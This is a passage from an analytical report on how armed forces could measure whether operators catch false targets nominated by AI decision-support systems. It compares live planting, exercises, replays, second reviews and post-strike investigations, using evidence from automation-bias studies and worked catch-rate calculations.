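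If headquarters puts false targets in one cell's queue, other units may also doubt that cell's real reports. The force could show them how it stops false targets from leaving the cell, and keep a record of every one for them to inspect afterwards. It should also promise to use false nominations only to measure how well operators catch errors. If a commander used them even once to catch a suspected leaker or a disliked subordinate, operators would have little reason to believe later assurances.

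Commanders' strongest reason to resist the programme may be that it would create evidence against them. Suppose a January report shows that a unit approves 60% of planted nominations based on outdated records. In March the unit attacks a school that its database lists as a barracks. An inquiry would ask what the commander had done about the problem since January. Without the report, the commander could more easily say that nobody knew of it. A cautious commander could therefore prefer never to measure the approval rate, even if measuring it would save lives.

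An independent custodian of the results could reduce this fear. American military aviation is a partial model. After a crash, safety investigators can promise some witnesses that their statements won't be used to punish them, while a separate investigation gathers evidence for legal purposes. A custodian could similarly protect individual operators' answers but release unit catch rates to an authorised inquiry into civilian deaths. Commanders would accept the programme more readily if the rates were withheld from such an inquiry, but there would then be much less pressure to act on a bad result.

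The Pentagon's director of operational test and evaluation would be a plausible custodian, because that office already sets standards for collecting data on weapons in service and is outside the units it would judge. The division that manages education on responsible AI seems too small. According to KJZZ, the GAO found that the division had filled only three of its ten authorised positions as of February 2026 and that the Pentagon was unlikely to fill the rest.

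A record of the test results can also help a commander. If a commander learned that operators were failing to catch outdated target records, and then halved the pace and ordered new imagery, the record would be good evidence that the commander took precautions. A commander who received the report and did nothing would have the most to fear from it.

### What civilian-protection advocates could object to

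Groups that work to protect civilians may worry that a good score would be used to argue for more strikes. Many of them already distrust the Pentagon's safeguards. Human Rights Watch (2023) called the current version of Directive 3000.09 an inadequate response to the ethical, legal and accountability concerns about autonomous weapons, although it did not discuss planted nominations.

If the force responds to better review by processing more nominations, operators could end up approving more wrong targets than before. Suppose a machine makes 1,000 nominations a day, 100 of them false, and operators catch 80% of the false ones. They approve 20 wrong targets a day. Training then raises the catch rate to 95%, and the force takes this as a reason to process 5,000 nominations a day. If the machine's error rate stays the same, 500 of those nominations are false, and operators approve 25 of them.

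Any report of the catch rate should include the estimated number of wrong approvals, so that a force can't present a higher rate as proof that fewer civilians are in danger. It should also state that the rate doesn't measure whether the expected harm to civilians would be lawful, since an operator can correctly identify a launcher without establishing that the harm to the family next door would be. Commanders would still have a duty to assess each attack, even with a catch rate of 99%.

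Advocates could still object that armed forces would publish good scores and classify bad ones. To reduce this problem, a force could commit in advance to slowing the queue if the catch rate fell below a set level, and have the custodian report every result to a legislative committee with access to secret information. The public might not see the figures for years, if ever, but legislators could ask why the force had not slowed the queue after a low score.

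## Could exercises, replays or audits answer the question with less risk?

A force could learn most of what it needs without showing a false target to anyone who can order a strike on it. It could run an *exercise*, in which operators work through an invented operation that contains planted errors. In a *replay*, operators judge the nominations from a recorded shift at their own consoles, which are disconnected from weapons. In a *second review*, other analysts re-examine a random sample of the nominations that operators approved. In a *post-strike investigation*, investigators try to establish what a weapon hit.

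| Method | What it measures | Errors it cannot see | How far behaviour differs from live work | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exercise | Catch rate and over-rejection rate for invented errors | Types the designers did not think of | A lot, because nobody can die and operators expect tricks | Operators learn habits that suit the exercise |
| Replay | Both rates, for recorded nominations whose truth is now clear | Errors that nobody has identified since | Somewhat: the screens and pace are real, the consequences are not | The recording enters the live network |
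| Second review | Share of approvals that were wrong | Errors that the reviewers also miss | Hardly at all | It takes skilled analysts away from other work |
| Post-strike investigation | Share of strikes that hit the wrong target | Wrong rejections, and errors that leave no clear evidence | Hardly at all | The harm has already happened |
| Live planting | Catch rate for planted errors | Types the designers did not plant | Somewhat, because planting makes operators more alert | A plant escapes or delays real work |

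### How people handle AI advice that is wrong

Researchers in several fields have deliberately shown people wrong AI advice, much as an exercise would. These experiments are good for identifying which errors people miss and which conditions make them miss more. But the catch rates vary so much between set-ups that none could substitute for a rate measured in live operations.

The share of errors people catch can depend heavily on the kind of error. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, asked 2,784 online workers to check greenhouse gas figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. The researchers had prepared the figures by hand and modelled the errors on mistakes that language models had made in the same task. Participants caught 82% of slips such as confused digits, and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category. They caught only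 31% of the errors that broke one of the rules for what counted as a valid figure, although the rules were at the bottom of every screen. An exercise using only slips would therefore have given a catch rate more than twice as high as one using only broken rules.

Participants also tended to wrongly reject the same items. Only 21% correctly judged one accurate figure, which looked wrong to anyone who did not know the difference between two ways of counting emissions from electricity.

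Half the participants had to type in the right figure whenever they flagged an error. They accepted more wrong figures but also rejected fewer correct ones, so their overall accuracy hardly changed. A targeting screen that requires a reason for a rejection but only one click for an approval might have the same effect. Requiring a reason for both would remove the imbalance, and an exercise could test whether that helps.

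Participants spent about 55 seconds on a table whether or not they judged it correctly, so a log of review times would have been a poor guide to their mistakes. The experiment was limited because it was short and most participants knew little about emissions. Nobody did the task without AI suggestions either, so it can't show how many of the mistakes the suggestions caused.

Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors*, tested professionals on their own kind of work. They showed 1,339 Greek teachers a pupil's exercise with a mark of 5 out of 10 and a list of which of the five answers were right. The fair mark was 8 for some teachers, making the 5 too harsh, and 2 for others, making it too lenient. The researchers randomly attributed the mark to an AI or a human colleague, and each teacher then gave their own mark.

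Teachers corrected a harsh mark less when they thought an AI had given it. When it was labelled "human", their own marks were on average 1.4 points from the fair mark. The AI label widened that gap by 0.3 points, or 22%, after statistical adjustment (the raw difference was 0.2 points). For lenient marks, the label made no significant difference, though that estimate was much less precise. Each teacher marked only one exercise, with no time pressure. Because the result is an average distance from the fair mark, it doesn't show how many teachers missed the error.

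The 1.4 points may matter more for targeting. Even with the right answers and a mark from a fallible colleague, the teachers did not get all the way to the fair mark. A wrong starting point seems to influence people regardless of its source, and a targeting operator starts from the machine's label.

It is unclear whether people defer more to a machine when it recommends harm. The teachers deferred to harsh AI marks, but *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024) suggests that people resist bad advice to kill more than bad advice to hold fire. In two simulations, people identified figures as enemies or civilians and then received random advice from a robot, which cut their accuracy by about 20%. They were less willing to change an identification from civilian to enemy than from enemy to civilian.

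### Experiments with soldiers and strikes

The best-known series of experiments on national security began in 2024, when Horowitz and Kahn published one on 9,000 adults in nine countries. In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave 236 West Point cadets the same task, in which people identified a target and could change their answer after receiving advice. They compared the cadets with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier sample. The cadets were less than half as likely to trust the AI when it was mistaken, according to Defense One (2026), and scored nearly twice as high on knowledge of AI.

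This result is encouraging, but the setting was quite different from a targeting cell. The 236 participants were volunteers from 529 cadets on an introductory course, and they earned a tiny bonus towards their grade for a survey that took a median of 12 minutes. The researchers can't prove that West Point's training caused the difference. The Greek result is also a reason not to assume that people who are comfortable with technology check it best, because the AI label had its clearest effect on younger, highly educated and technologically confident teachers.

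*The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026) describes an experiment Shereshevsky ran with Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross. Participants were more willing to approve strikes when the information came from human intelligence officers than from a decision-support system, especially if many bystanders might be harmed. More detailed information removed the difference, and the researchers found no sign that people deferred to the machine. Shereshevsky cautions that this is a single study. It also measured participants' willingness to approve strikes rather than their ability to catch errors, and someone who distrusts machines in general may still fail to notice that a system has mistaken a lorry for a launcher.

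In the field study *Robots in the moral loop*, no participant who received a robot's ethical advice on a military decision mentioned following it blindly. But few people would describe their own decision that way, which is a good reason to measure how operators respond to errors instead of asking them.

People can defer to AI far more in civilian work. *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (University of Washington, 2025) describes an experiment in which people choosing between job applicants showed little bias on their own, but followed severely biased AI recommendations about 90% of the time.

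### Exercises: safe enough for the worst cases

An exercise is the only safe way to test some of the most dangerous situations. Designers can flood the queue with nominations, send false tracks to an air-defence crew that has seconds to decide, or nominate a real launcher without flagging the school next to it. They can also give half the operators a different screen and compare the results. The Australian Army Research Centre ran a tightly controlled choice experiment on AI-supported battlefield decisions after a pilot study recommended better control of confounding factors.

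An exercise will probably overstate the catch rate. Operators know that it contains planted errors, and a one-day exercise must contain many of them to produce a useful count. Radiologists missed far fewer cancers in a special session where half the cases were cancers than when the same cases arrived in their routine work.

The number of errors in an exercise may affect operators more than the briefing does. *Study published*, an account by the German research centre TRR 318 of its own work, reports an experiment in which telling people to question every piece of AI advice hardly changed how they used it, but they did react as the AI made more mistakes. If operators behave the same way, an exercise in which a quarter of the nominations are false won't be realistic, even if the briefing contains no warning.

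Operators may also behave differently in an exercise because no one can get hurt. Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026) reproduces the abstract of a study in which trust in military AI varied with how high people thought the stakes were. An exercise can raise the stakes only by making operators' scores matter, which gives them a reason to please the examiner.

### Replays: real data without a real target

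The University of Washington team used AI-written CVs, and its senior author said that real hiring data was almost impossible to get. An armed force, by contrast, already owns the recordings that a realistic test needs. It could take a shift that another unit worked some months ago, restore every data feed to what it held at each minute, and have operators judge the nominations at the original pace. Replaying a night shift at night would also reproduce some of the fatigue. Building a convincing system is feasible, since *Black Box Warfare* (2026) used a high-fidelity replica of an AI decision-support system for military targeting.

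Operators cannot gather new information during a replay. An operator who doubts that a nominated target is a launcher can ask for another drone pass, but can see one only if a drone flew it at the time. The designers should log these requests and decide beforehand how to score them. Otherwise, operators will lose marks for doing what they should do in live work.

According to Kahn and colleagues, a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera found that people make more automation-bias errors with a machine that is constantly accurate than with one whose accuracy varies. A replay with extra errors could therefore hide the problem the force is looking for, but keeping false nominations as rare as they are in real work takes a great deal of operators' time. If the machine is wrong 5% of the time, the invented unit's ten operators must judge 4,920 nominations between them to meet 246 errors. At ten minutes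 per nomination, that takes each operator 82 hours. If the machine is wrong 0.5% of the time, it takes each operator 820 hours, or about half a year's work.

The force could save time by adding errors to a replay, but even one may change how operators respond to later nominations. In *AI-Assisted Human Evaluation of Machine Translation* (2024), people checked errors that an AI had marked in translated text. They accepted 84% of the AI's suggestions in the document just before one in which an error had deliberately been left unmarked, and 73% in the document just after. An operator's response to the first false nomination in a replay is therefore the best guide to ordinary work.

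A replay poses little physical risk as long as the consoles are disconnected from live systems. If they aren't, people could mistake the replayed targets for real ones, as they did with NORAD's test data in 1979. The error could also be larger than with a single planted target, because a replay contains a whole shift of convincing targets.

### Second review: looking for the machine's own errors

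A second review samples errors the machine actually made, so it avoids the mismatch between planted and natural errors. It also examines decisions operators made in live work, where the consequences were real.

Suppose the invented unit approves 3,000 nominations in about a month. Analysts re-examine a random sample of 300, with plenty of time and later imagery, and find that six were wrong. That is an error rate of 2% among approvals, with a 95% interval from about 0.7% to 4.3%. At that rate, about 60 of the 3,000 approvals would be wrong.

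The share of approvals that were wrong doesn't show how often operators catch errors, because it leaves out the errors they stopped. That share would be 2% if the machine was wrong 2% of the time and operators caught nothing, or if it was wrong 10% of the time and they caught about 82% of its errors.

To tell these situations apart, the analysts must review the rejections too. Suppose the unit rejected 200 nominations in the same month, and a review of all of them finds that 140 were false and 60 were correct. The catch rate is then

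140 / (140 + 60) = 70%

where the 60 in the formula is the estimated number of wrong approvals. The over-rejection rate is the 60 correct nominations that operators rejected, divided by all 3,000 correct ones, or 2%. So one audit of approvals and rejections supplies both numbers without planting anything.

The drawback is that the catch rate is imprecise, with an interval from roughly 52% to 86%, because the estimate of wrong approvals is based on six cases. Narrowing the interval to five percentage points either side would mean reviewing about 1,600 of the 3,000 approvals. At two hours each, measuring one unit's catch rate for one month would take 3,200 hours, or about two people's work for a year.

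### When the reviewers miss the same things

The estimate also depends on how well reviewers recognise errors. If they find only two-thirds of the wrong approvals in the sample, there were nine, not six, and the catch rate is 61%. Reviewers who wrongly marked 1% of the sample's correct approvals as errors would add about three false alarms to the six genuine errors.

Reviewers could agree with each other and still be wrong. Beck and colleagues point out that when several people see the same AI suggestion, their agreement can make the work look better than it is, because the suggestion influences them all in the same way. *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* (2023) reports that people who had worked with a biased AI kept making its kind of error after they stopped using it. An analyst who has spent years with the targeting software may therefore see a launcher where the software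 would, even with the yellow box removed.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) notes that people are more likely to agree with an AI's decision if they see it before forming their own. Reviewers should therefore say what the object is before they see the software's label, and should not know whether the operator approved the nomination. Mixing approved and rejected nominations would help to hide the operator's decision.

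New information probably helps more than a second reviewer who sees the same material. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) found that AI predictions did not improve radiologists' performance on average, but contextual information that the AI lacked did. The radiologists also treated the AI's prediction and their own information as independent when they were not. Similarly, a reviewer who reaches the same conclusion as the operator from the same photograph adds little. A photograph from the following week, or an analyst from another agency with its own sources, could add a good deal.

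A force can also test the reviewers by adding known errors to the nominations they review. If they find 16 of 20, they are probably missing some of the natural errors too. This is still planting and has the same problems of realism, but a planted error that a reviewer misses won't lead to a strike. The reviewers can also work after the operation, so they don't delay it. However, if they find an error in a nomination whose strike is still to come, someone has to stop the strike at once.

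### Investigation after the strike

A post-strike investigation covers the whole process from first detection to explosion, including the roles of the lawyers and the commander. It can also uncover kinds of error that no test designer would have thought to plant. For example, the inquiry into the Minab school strike traced a warning that had never reached the targeting database.

Most investigations begin with a complaint or a news report, so they can't give an error rate. Choosing strikes at random would fix that, but many results would be inconclusive. Suppose investigators examine 300 strikes, find that six hit the wrong target, and can't tell whether another 40 did. The error rate could be from about 2% to 15%. Most of the doubtful cases may involve people in vehicles, where the machine's errors could also be most common.

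Investigators also have to separate what the operator could have known from what came to light later. If a family moved into a command post an hour before the attack, the strike killed civilians but the nomination may have been correct. An investigation can check a second review's count of wrong approvals, but it can't produce a catch rate by itself because it leaves out rejected targets.

### Making the methods check one another

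The second review is the natural place to start because the others depend on its results. It shows which kinds of error the machine makes and in what proportions, and it finds some of the errors that operators missed.

The force can then replay those errors to measure how much replays overstate operators' catch rate. In the worked example, it has identified 140 errors that operators caught and six that they missed. The six represent about 60 missed errors, so each counts ten times. Suppose comparable operators who have never seen the cases catch 126 of the 140 and three of the six in a replay. Their weighted catch rate is (126 + 30) / 200, or 78%, compared with 70% for the same errors in live work. The eight-point difference could easily be due to chance, because it depends heavily on six cases. Pooling data from 20 such units would provide about 120 missed errors and a much more precise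 estimate. If the difference persisted, the force could subtract it from later replay scores.

Exercises could then use errors of known difficulty to test operators in emergencies that the recordings don't contain, and investigations of randomly chosen strikes could show whether the reviewers were missing whole categories of error. A force that did all this would have a fair estimate of its catch rate before it planted anything in a live queue. It would also have a library of natural errors to plant, with a record of how hard each one is to catch.

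Live planting would add most where audits find too few errors for a reliable estimate. If only 0.1% of approvals are wrong, a review of 3,000 would find about three on average. Planting could still show whether operators had stopped checking, but it also distorts their behaviour most when real errors are this rare. The least distorting version would give each operator a single plant from the tested library. If operators caught 80% of these errors in replay and 70% in live work, about 290 decisions in each setting would usually be enough to detect the difference. The live decisions would require 290 operators, or 29 units like the invented one, and would take five days at two plants per unit a day.

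Live planting may also be justified where nobody can establish the truth afterwards, such as who was in a vehicle, because the designers of a plant know the answer from the start. A third use is to warn that a unit has begun approving nearly everything. A sequence of live plants can reveal this within a couple of weeks, while an audit takes longer because enough errors must accumulate before analysts can examine them. Even then, the force should try a surprise replay first, and plant live nominations only if it suspects that the unit checks carefully in replays but not on an ordinary shift.
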